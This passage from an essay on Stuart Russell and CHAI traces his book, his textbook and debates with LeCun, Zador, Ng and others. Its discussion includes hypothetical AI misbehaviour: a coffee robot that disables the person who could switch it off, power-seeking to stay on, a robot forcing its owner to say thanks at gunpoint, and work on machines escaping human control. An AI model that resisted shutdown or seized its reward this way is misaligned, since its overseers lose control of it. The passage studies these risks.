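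Another result complicates Russell's comparison between switching off a superhuman machine and beating AlphaGo. A few years after he made the comparison, he, Adam Gleave and other researchers found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Russell described it as a silly strategy that no human would fall for. He reasonably took this as evidence that systems built with deep learning fail in ways nobody can predict, so it isn't enough for them to seem to work. But the result also suggests that people might find more ways to defeat a superhuman machine than his comparison allowed, at least until its designers or the machine itself fix the weakness.

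CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online, and more than 200 in 2023. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. This sample was biased in the workshop's favor, since CHAI chose whom to invite from the recommendations of past participants. Shah's Alignment Newsletter reached people who weren't invited. It began as a series of emails within CHAI and became public in April 2018. By 2020, it had more than 1,700 subscribers and summaries of almost 1,500 technical papers.

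Government money came slowly, even after Russell had the technical framework he thought funders were waiting for. CHAI didn't hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, when the National Science Foundation paid for 51 people to spend a weekend in Berkeley planning research on provably safe AI. They included specialists in AI, programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, and a few people from health care, defence and law.

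### Where its students went

CHAI's graduates are probably its most important product. CHAI's *Our People*, as it stood in September 2026, gives posts for 15 former PhD students under the heading of alumni:

| Type of employer | Former PhD students |
|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| Organisations working on AI safety | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) |
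| Universities | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| Other companies | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Gleave founded FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Others work on safety at AI companies: Shah is on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, and Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's students, also went to Google DeepMind, as did Alex Turner, a former research fellow who co-wrote the paper on power.

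CHAI had ties to AI companies from early on. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, when CHAI was starting, and Rosie Campbell, CHAI's first assistant director, later worked at OpenAI too. Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote a 2021 paper with Gleave and Russell on how to measure the difference between two reward functions.

The academics, by contrast, matter because they can train their own students. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after giving a job talk about misaligned AI and Russell's alternative. If so, a hiring committee had accepted the subject as computer science, which is more than most of the 2015 letter's signatories had committed to. By the time of that report, Sadigh had published 44 papers since July 2016, and Russell counted 33 as directly related to CHAI's goals. He counted 12 of Fisac's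 21.

At least two of these people were interested in safety before they came to CHAI. Fisac became interested when he took a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before CHAI opened. Shah had started a PhD on programming languages and was already convinced that safe AI was important when he joined CHAI in his fourth year. CHAI gave him a place to work on it, and without that he might have had to finish a thesis on something else. This is much what Open Philanthropy had hoped CHAI would do.

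CHAI may also have drawn students to Berkeley. The admissions committee of Berkeley's AI laboratory noticed that more and more applicants mentioned CHAI by name, and a record six new PhD students joined in autumn 2020 to work with Russell and Dragan. Several CHAI faculty sat on that committee, so they may have been quick to notice mentions of the center.

### CHAI in 2025 and 2026

Russell still leads CHAI, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director and Sarah Otis as assistant director. Since 2022 he has also directed a second Berkeley centre, on ethics, science and the public. CHAI lists ten faculty members, including two newer Berkeley professors, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who work mainly on health and inequality. It also lists 20 PhD students, but it doesn't seem to keep its listings up to date. One professor's entry still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and seven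 of the students began in 2019 or 2020 and may well have left. Only one student began in 2025, compared with six in 2020, which may mean that CHAI is shrinking or just that its website is out of date.

CHAI's output has also become harder to check. In September 2026, the latest annual report listed on its website was for the year to May 2023.

The research now deals much more with current systems. Ben Plaut, a postdoc, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, because he thinks many safety failures come from models applying what they have learned where it doesn't fit. In 2024 he and three colleagues presented a paper on letting a machine get help from a mentor when it meets such inputs. An intern has been measuring whether agents built from language models will hand over control when they are about to fail. Another postdoc, Michael Cohen, has worked out conditions under which a machine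 that plans far ahead would try to escape human control, and has worked on rules to prevent it. A student and an intern have been looking for faster ways to calculate with Bayesian networks, an old interest of Russell's.

CHAI's interns have also contributed to the theory. Garber, for example, worked on the partially observable off-switch game as an intern. Cassidy Laidlaw, whose AI assistant builds houses in Minecraft, is one of CHAI's PhD students.

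Laidlaw presented that work at CHAI's workshop in June 2025. CHAI's programme lists a session the next day on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. CHAI invited about 250 people to its June 2026 workshop at Asilomar. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists 15 areas for posters, from guardrails for language models to formal verification. Assistance games and human-AI collaboration in general are grouped together as one of the 15.

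CHAI is no longer the obvious place for researchers in the field to meet. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a meeting in December 2025 that drew more than 300 of them, where Gleave gave a talk reviewing the year. Gleave is a former CHAI student, and his organisation, FAR.AI, had now held a bigger workshop than CHAI. Anyone trying to build a field should be pleased about that, though it makes CHAI less necessary.

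### One funder and one idea

CHAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy is a weakness. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch, the renewal, the computers and some of the interns, and its own advisers judged whether CHAI had a good reputation. The people involved also knew each other well. Daniel Dewey, who had written the 2015 research priorities with Russell and Tegmark, was later the investigator for Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant to BERI. There is no sign of anything improper, but a funder that knows its grantee so well is badly placed to notice if the work is going wrong.

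The money is less likely to have changed Russell's views. He had been arguing the same case in public since 2013, and Open Philanthropy chose him because he already worried about the risks it cared about most. The greater danger was that Open Philanthropy might lose interest. Russell describes CHAI's supporters as independent donors, which suggests there is more than one, and some students have brought their own funding. Laidlaw, for example, has a fellowship from the US defence department, and others have had awards from the Hertz Foundation and the Cooperative AI programme. The five-year renewal from 2021 was due to end around the beginning of 2026, but CHAI was still holding workshops that June.

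CHAI's publications give little support to the other worry, that it relied too much on Russell's own proposal. By 2023 CHAI was also working on social-media algorithms, attacks on deep-learning systems, cooperation among many machines and the effects of AI on society. In a long 2020 report, Critch and David Krueger moved away from the case of one machine and one person, and warned about what might happen when many separately designed systems interact.

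But this breadth makes it harder to say the proposal has succeeded. Russell wrote in 2020 that the field was unlikely to give up the standard model "unless and until there is convincing evidence" that his alternative could replace it in practice. He suggested trying it on recommender systems, digital assistants, household robots and financial advice, and said that many branches of AI, including search and planning, would need rebuilding to handle uncertain objectives. Five years later, the most ambitious test involved building a house in Minecraft. By then, the companies that hired CHAI's graduates had built assistants for hundreds of millions of people, mostly by training them on human feedback.

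## What did his book for general readers and his revised textbook change?

CHAI could reach only people who read research papers or came to its workshops. In October 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*. He wrote it for general readers but hoped it would also help in "convincing specialists in artificial intelligence to rethink their fundamental assumptions". Six months later, he and Norvig published a fourth edition of their textbook that made the same argument to students. *Human Compatible* was received respectfully, but there is little sign that it changed many specialists' minds. The textbook reaches far more future researchers, but Russell and Norvig changed its introduction much more than its technical chapters.

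### From bacteria to the control problem

*Human Compatible* has three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 explain what intelligence is in people and machines, with four appendices of technical background. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the misuse of AI, the control problem and the debate about it. Chapters 7 to 10 present Russell's alternative, which rests on his three principles.

Russell starts his discussion of intelligence with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut. It swims in a straight line, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and swims again. When it senses glucose increasing, it swims longer and tumbles less, so it tends to end up where the food is. Russell counts this as a small amount of intelligence, because what the bacterium does is likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. But if every trail of glucose led to a drop of poison, the bacterium would keep following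 the trails. Russell uses this example to show that it can't learn. The example also illustrates the danger he is leading up to, that of pursuing a stand-in for what really matters.

Russell treats intelligence as getting what one wants, which lets him introduce his objection to the standard model without mathematics. He warns specialists that replacing that model would mean removing part of the foundations of AI and redoing much of the work that depends on them.

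Russell promises too much in the opening chapter, though, when he writes that machines uncertain about people's objectives will "necessarily defer to humans". In his own group's off-switch game, published three years before the book, a machine defers only when it expects the person's judgement to be good enough.

Russell is more careful in a later chapter, where he discusses a machine that cheats by seizing its own reward. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". A weak robot has to take out the rubbish to hear it, but a strong one could hold her at gunpoint and make her say it a million times. He argues that the robot should treat the words only as evidence of how well it is doing. Forced thanks are poor evidence, so the robot gains nothing by extracting them.

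The robot still needs some initial idea of what people might want, and Russell admits that this is hard to get right. If someone values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a robot that never considered such a pattern can't learn it, however long it watches. But a robot that treats every possible pattern as equally plausible can't generalise, and might learn only what a paperclip is worth to her at 12:08 on one January morning. Russell says no working machine solves this problem, but he thinks the general idea fits within current machine learning.

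### How readers took it

Both of those examples come from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in January 2020. Alexander compared Russell's book with *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, until then the best-known book on the subject. Bostrom had explored outlandish possibilities, such as a machine that puts everyone into frozen storage so that nobody can switch it off. Russell mostly writes about Robbie, a household robot, and his owner Harriet, who wants him to do the shopping and book her appointments. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along. When he looked for the strange ideas, he found they were all still there, but they somehow sounded normal.

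Part of the difference is that Russell claims less. He argues only that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become more capable than people, and that it would be sensible to prepare. His argument doesn't depend on machines becoming superintelligent overnight or building swarms of tiny robots. He had also learned to be wary of how such claims sound in the press. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* retells his story of a private meeting at which he guessed that superintelligence might arrive in his children's lifetime and added that this was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

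Alexander thought the book mattered partly because it existed. He called it proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". It was proof only that one top scientist, Russell, thought so, and he had been saying so for six years. Alexander had also been worried about AI long before he read the book, and it cites his blog. His review is therefore good evidence of how the book reads, but not of whether it persuades anyone.

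The endorsements printed in the paperback are a little more informative. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leaders of deep learning, called the book "essential reading if you care about our future", several years before he made the subject his main concern. Judea Pearl, whose Bayesian networks had shaped Russell's research, wrote that it "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". He contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists", and Russell must have hoped that his standing in the field would have this effect. But publishers print only favourable endorsements, and Pearl was hardly neutral, since he contributed a section to the new edition of Russell's textbook.

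Newspaper reviewers were mostly enthusiastic. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year. James McConnachie in *The Times* found it fascinating, but thought the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy.

### Would a superintelligent machine have common sense?

The sharpest reviews came from people who work on AI or its ethics. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that Russell hadn't convinced him that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in that.

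The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection in the *New York Times*. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) argued that Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine as flexible as a human mind and as fast and precise as a computer, but without common sense. She doubted that these qualities can be combined so freely. Emotions, biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, so a machine without them might not be. She cited Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". People's neurons do rapid calculations all the time, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill.

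Mitchell also thought that such a machine would develop its objectives as it grew up in human society, rather than have them inserted by anyone. She expected common sense and social judgement to temper how it pursued them. She admitted that she couldn't prove any of this.

Her objection works well against some of Russell's examples. In one that she quotes, a climate-control system "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero", which makes the machine sound as if it has misunderstood its instructions. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A successful con man has excellent social judgement and knows what his victims want, but he isn't trying to give it to them. Similarly, a machine could understand that people want to live and still have an objective that gives this no weight.

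The central disagreement is whether a machine that comes to understand human values will also come to share them. Mitchell thinks the two develop together, at least in anything generally intelligent. Russell thinks a machine could understand human values without sharing them. Language models have since provided partial support for Mitchell's view, because they learn a good deal of common sense from human writing without anyone programming it in. But their developers still train them afterwards to behave as people want, which would be unnecessary if good behaviour came with understanding. Hofstadter's example is less of a problem for Russell, since a machine that can't add quickly on its own could still use a calculator.

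### Do social-media algorithms change what people want?

Russell used social media as a real example for readers who found superintelligence remote. The algorithms that select what people see are typically designed to maximise clicks. Russell says they do this by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than by simply showing people things they like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push users towards the extremes. He lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracy and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

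This is several claims, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 10% of the posts she sees and a partisan clicks on 20%. If the algorithm leaves her as she is, it gets 100 clicks from 1,000 posts. If it could turn her into a partisan by showing her 100 posts that she ignores, it would get 180 clicks from the other 900. An algorithm that maximises clicks over all 1,000 posts would therefore do better by changing her. An algorithm that picks each post for its chance of an immediate click gains nothing by showing her posts she ignores, though it might still change her by accident.

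Russell describes the usual objective as the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, which sounds more like the short-sighted kind. If so, the algorithms might still do harm, but they wouldn't be learning, as he says they do, to modify the user's mind to get later clicks.

By January 2020, Alexander was sceptical that users had really become more extreme. He cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and recent studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and may even have moderated them. He pointed out that some of this evidence was only correlational, and that YouTube's older algorithms, which those studies did not cover, may have been worse.

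Andrew Guess and colleagues published a better test in *Science* in 2023. For about three months around the 2020 American election, they showed some of the Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment can't rule out slower changes over many years, or changes in society that affect everyone whichever feed they see. It also didn't measure whether people had become more predictable.

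On this evidence, Russell's mechanism is possible but unproven, and he had no good grounds for tying it so confidently to the fate of NATO. He was no more cautious in October 2021, when he told the *Guardian* that the problem was "unfolding now". Davis (2021), in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, also reported him as saying that the algorithms were brainwashing users to make them more predictable.

Russell's argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on his being right about Facebook. Still, Alexander worried about the book's credibility. He read Russell as building on the public's fears about deepfakes, biased algorithms and radicalisation, then saying that future AI will be like this but worse. Alexander thought this was probably a brilliant way to persuade people, but that readers might discount the warning about future AI too if the present-day fears turned out to be exaggerated.

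Russell also made his case to the public in talks. He presented the book's three principles in a 2017 TED talk, two years before the book came out. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series by a prominent thinker. Prospect connected the lectures with the book and described their subject as the kind of machine mind people are building. The four lectures covered superintelligence, weapons, jobs and his proposed solution, so they broadened his case more than they added new arguments.

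### What changed in the textbook

It is harder for students to ignore an assigned textbook than for specialists to ignore a popular book. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2009) discussed the danger of AI mostly near the end, where it surveyed what Good, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others had said. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2020) changed the basic definition of an AI system. They no longer assume that the machine's objective is fixed and known to it, and they allow it to be uncertain about what the people it works for want.

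They explain why within the first few pages, in a section called "Beneficial machines", and this time they give their own view. The standard model has been a useful guide, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, but is "probably not the right model in the long run". Their main example is a self-driving car, which might be told to reach its destination safely. Other drivers make every road somewhat risky, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk is worth taking, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how much it may shake up its passenger. Such questions are hard to answer in advance.

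Russell and Norvig call the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences the value alignment problem. They explain that the field could neglect it for so long because, when a system runs only in a laboratory or a simulator, researchers can reset it, correct the objective and try again. That stops working once the system is out in the world, and the more intelligent the system, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective.

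At the end of this introductory chapter, they go further and describe the "gorilla problem". About seven million years ago, one primate species split into two branches. One led to gorillas, which now have almost no control over their future because the other led to humans. If superhuman AI would do the same to people, they write, "perhaps we should stop work on AI" and give up its benefits. They don't recommend stopping, however, because they think a machine would take control only through a design failure, which Russell's alternative could prevent.

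The rest of the book is much less changed. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all AI research had followed the standard model, so almost all of their technical material does too. The contents of the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, which has over a thousand pages of main text, show how much room the new approach gets:

| Section | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Risks and Benefits of AI | 3 pages |
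| Unknown Preferences | 4 pages |
| Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 3 pages |
| The Ethics of AI | 19 pages |

Assistance games, the centre of Russell's proposal, don't have their own section heading. This is probably fair, since the field had produced only "some early results" of this kind, but it means a student learns in chapter 1 that the standard model is wrong and then spends most of the course learning to use it.

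The introduction also makes one of the early results sound stronger than it is. Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". That holds in their version of the off-switch game, in which the person never makes a mistake, but not for machines in general, because a designer could also create that incentive by rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown.

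### What students learn from it

Enthusiasts expected the new edition to have a large effect. One reader predicted online that everyone who took a computer science degree from 2020 onwards would know there was a problem. But lecturers don't teach everything in a textbook. Norvig said he and Russell had kept a lot of old material in the fourth edition "even though we know people are skipping it".

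Courses may well skip the chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety, which is the second to last in the book. Russell and Norvig estimated for the previous edition that each chapter needs about a week of lectures and the whole book takes two semesters, so a one-semester course has to leave out about half of it. Nearly every course starts with chapter 1, which is a good reason to put the argument about objectives there.

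Some lecturers do get to the later chapter. One set of course slides, *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, appears to follow it closely, covering autonomous weapons, surveillance, fairness, trust, jobs and robot rights before AI safety. The safety section says that software engineers have traditionally checked whether a program is correct rather than whether it is safe. It warns about unintended side effects and suggests a "low impact" approach, in which a machine maximises its utility minus its total effect on the world. A robot fetching coffee would then lose points for knocking over a vase on the way, even if its instructions didn't mention vases. The section ends by advising students to "take great care with the midas problem", Russell and Norvig's name for people getting exactly what they asked for and regretting it.

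Slides for another course that assigns the chapter cover safety in three lines, on value alignment, robustness and allowing people to intervene. So at least a few students hear about the problem in lectures, but two courses are far too few to show how common this is. The slides also don't show whether hearing about it in one lecture changes what students do later.

Students may also be learning an ageing version of the argument. Pearson, the publisher, dates one Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* to July 2024, but it is still the fourth edition. They wrote it before chatbots based on large language models came into general use and before human feedback became the usual way to train them.

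### Does Norvig agree?

Since Norvig's name is also on the textbook, its first chapter seems to commit him to Russell's position. He had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the open letter in 2015, so he clearly thought the subject deserved attention. But his emphasis is different. In a 2020 podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Peter Norvig, Google’s Director of Research*, he was asked what had changed most since the third edition, and he named deep learning, some practical advice and the philosophy chapter. He said the old chapter had been mostly about puzzles such as whether a machine can really understand Chinese, and the new one was about "unfairness, autonomous weapons and these much more important issues". He didn't mention the change Russell cared about most, which concerned losing control of superhuman machines.

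He also doubted that AI needs its own ethical principles. He thought many of the existing ones apply to all engineers, or to anyone living in a society, and that the useful rules would be much more specific, such as rules on what a company may do with face recognition. This fits poorly with the view that the whole field has the wrong foundations.

Norvig was skeptical of a coming singularity, a moment when machine progress outpaces people. He said that an exponential curve shoots upwards on ordinary graph paper, which makes the present look special, but on logarithmic paper it is a straight line, and tomorrow looks much like yesterday. He was right about the mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether a singularity is coming. A quantity that doubles every year still passes particular levels on particular dates, and human ability might be one of those levels.

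Russell and Norvig clearly agree that setting objectives is difficult. In a talk about the textbook, summarised by the Foresight Institute, Norvig said that the hard part of AI is deciding what to optimise, rather than the algorithms, which is close to Russell's first premise. Someone who had spoken to Norvig at a conference in 2012 recalled him saying that it could be quite hard to get good results from human-level AI, but that such AI was probably a few centuries away. If that memory is accurate and Norvig still thought so in 2020, he could sincerely put his name to everything in the first chapter without sharing Russell's sense of urgency.

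## How did leading AI researchers answer him?

Few of Russell's critics denied that a badly designed machine could do harm. Some thought machines capable of taking control were too far off to worry about, or would never exist. Others thought anyone clever enough to build one would be sensible enough to keep it safe. Progress since then has badly weakened the claim that such machines are far off, but whether their designers would keep them safe is still disputed.

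### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 AAAI asked 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of the term. Eighty fellows (41%) replied anonymously, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019):

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
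|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His reasoning has some merit, because forecasts of technology three decades ahead are rarely reliable, and working on them takes time away from problems that already exist.

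But Russell was one of the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had, in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have said that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, though that would also have been an exaggeration, if a smaller one.

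Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he listed some points of agreement, including that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He didn't defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years", which was the point in dispute.

Etzioni's better argument was about autonomy rather than dates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very good at answering questions and still do nothing until somebody asks one. That is a fair objection to anyone who infers danger from intelligence alone, but it is less reassuring now than it was then, because companies have found that customers want autonomy. By 2026 they were selling agents that browse the web, send email and write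 software with little supervision.

### Impossible, or as far off as Mars?

In the same month, a Stanford panel that included Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further than Etzioni had. In the first report of AI100, the hundred-year programme that Horvitz had set up, the panel wrote that superhuman robots like those in films were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

Russell was astonished, and said it was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they'd always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the report gave no argument, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. I know of no good answer.

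Still, Russell read the sentence uncharitably. The panel was describing a North American city up to 2030 and contrasting it with films, and it hedged with "probably". Russell also said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken such a view. Twenty of the fellows in Etzioni's poll had answered "never" a few months earlier, though anonymously.

The panel did have a reason to think general-purpose machines weren't close. Each application of AI, it said, needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but the same language model can now draft a contract and debug a program without being rebuilt for each task. The next panel sounded more worried. In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) warned of harms that were "no longer hypothetical", but they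 mostly meant problems such as bias and lost privacy, not superhuman machines.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*). He never said that superintelligence was impossible, and his objection was as much about usefulness as about timing. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he didn't know how to "productively work on that". One reader of the LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* thought this seemed accurate even after looking into the subject. Ng had already served on one committee on the subject, the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. Fortune (2016) reported that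 he didn't mind other people starting such committees but didn't want to be on one.

Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If the danger is 50 years away and the solution takes 40, people must start within ten years. His example was an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, which nobody would ignore until 2068. He also disagreed with Ng's Mars comparison. Companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe.

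Russell's asteroid analogy works against the objection that superhuman AI is far off, but not against the objection that early work on it would be of little use. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would be built. Russell's group did find problems to work on, such as the off-switch game, but developers went on to build systems quite unlike the machines in the group's papers. Ng was at least partly right that it would be hard to know what early work should focus on.

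He was much less right about the hundreds of years. By late 2026 AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so "probably impossible" now looks very hard to defend. These systems don't clearly meet the definition of superintelligence in Etzioni's poll, which covers practically every field, so the fellows were probably correct that it wouldn't arrive within ten years.

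AI progress has been awkward for Russell too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell said he was more conservative than most AI experts about when superintelligent AI would arrive, and would be reasonably confident of it by the end of the century. He also said that deep-learning systems don't really know things, and can't read a book and then use it to design a radio telescope. Pinker agreed, and thought the field had already stalled in some ways.

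### Could a machine be that clever and miss the point?

Brooks had a different objection, which doesn't depend on dates. As Russell quotes him, he thought no program could be smart enough to "invent ways to subvert human society" to achieve goals people had given it, yet not understand the problems it was causing them. To outwit a government, a machine has to predict what officials will notice, resent and resist. A machine that can do this knows a great deal about people, presumably including what they meant when they gave it the job. In an earlier essay on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks had argued that a machine would need both intent and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards people, and that deep learning doesn't give it intent.

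Russell granted that the machine may well know it is causing problems, but he said it won't treat them as problems, because they involve things its objective leaves out.

This refutes Brooks's literal claim, but it assumes that the machine has a fixed objective that its understanding can't change. If developers instead train a machine to do what its instructions mean, its knowledge of people helps determine what it is trying to do, and Brooks's argument is stronger. Today's language models partly work this way. A model asked to cut a company's costs won't normally suggest burning down the offices, even though nobody told it not to. It is less clear how reliably models behave this way when developers also reward them heavily for getting results.

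### Fetching the coffee

The longest exchange took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who worked at the company, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had just published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Intelligence doesn't create that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do".

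LeCun posted the article, and Russell, Bengio and Rossi joined the argument in the comments. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the name for Omohundro's idea that machines with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

LeCun had earlier told the BBC that robots wouldn't have drives such as self-preservation, because nobody would build them in. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that this was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun thought Russell was calling him stupid.

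Russell now put his argument as a small Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine chooses a series of actions whose outcomes have known probabilities. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

If the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of using the switch, the robot expects 0.99 from going straight for the coffee and 1 from pressing the button first. The best plan therefore starts with the button, even if the person's chance of interfering is one in a million. The model doesn't mention survival, power or hatred. Russell said that nobody could address this point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

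Zador answered that the coffee robot example proves very little about the world. People might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carries a 2% risk of ending up with no coffee, the robot's expected reward is 0.98, and it does better to leave the person alone. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

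Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. He said killing people was like answering 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural solution.

I think Zador was right that a toy model can't show how often machines would do this. But he conceded more with his force field than he seems to have noticed, because a robot that nobody can ever switch off is out of control even if it never hurts anyone. Russell pointed out that such an outcome was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

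*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later said that "confusion hangs thick in the air", partly because both sides had overlooked how likely power-seeking is. The 2021 paper on power that CHAI's Alex Turner co-wrote gave a partial answer. In many simple environments where a machine can be switched off, most possible reward functions make it optimal for the machine to stay on. But designers don't pick reward functions at random, and LeCun's argument was about what designers would do.

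### Cars without brakes

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and yet give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when no one would have a reason to leave out the brakes.

As a fallback, he argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. If it misbehaves, he said, people can attack it physically, just as a virus can kill someone far more intelligent than itself. Or they can build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He claimed that with similar computing power the second machine would "win every time", because specialised machines always beat general ones.

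These arguments are weaker than the point about brakes. A robot that becomes harmless after delivering the coffee may already have hurt someone on the way, and many of the most valuable jobs, such as running a power grid, never end. General language models have since beaten specialised programs at many tasks, so "always" was wrong. Russell called the proposed solution "frankly terrifying" and said he supposed the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the defending machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong objectives. LeCun said they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines.

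The brakes deserve a closer look. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 10 for harming anyone, and later another for locking people out of the kitchen:

| Robot's plan | Coffee only | Penalty for harm | Penalty for locking too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person first | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Lock the person out first | 1 | 1 | −9 |

With the first penalty, the robot locks the person out instead of hurting her, and with the second added, it just fetches the coffee. LeCun thought people could keep correcting mistakes as they appeared, as engineers had done when early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. The robot might hide the switch or send the person on an errand, and the designers would have to foresee every such trick or survive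 each one long enough to add a penalty.

### Facebook and the oil companies

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that aren't aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He mentioned social-media algorithms that maximise clicks, and photo-labelling software that minimises the total number of errors, as if every error were equally bad.

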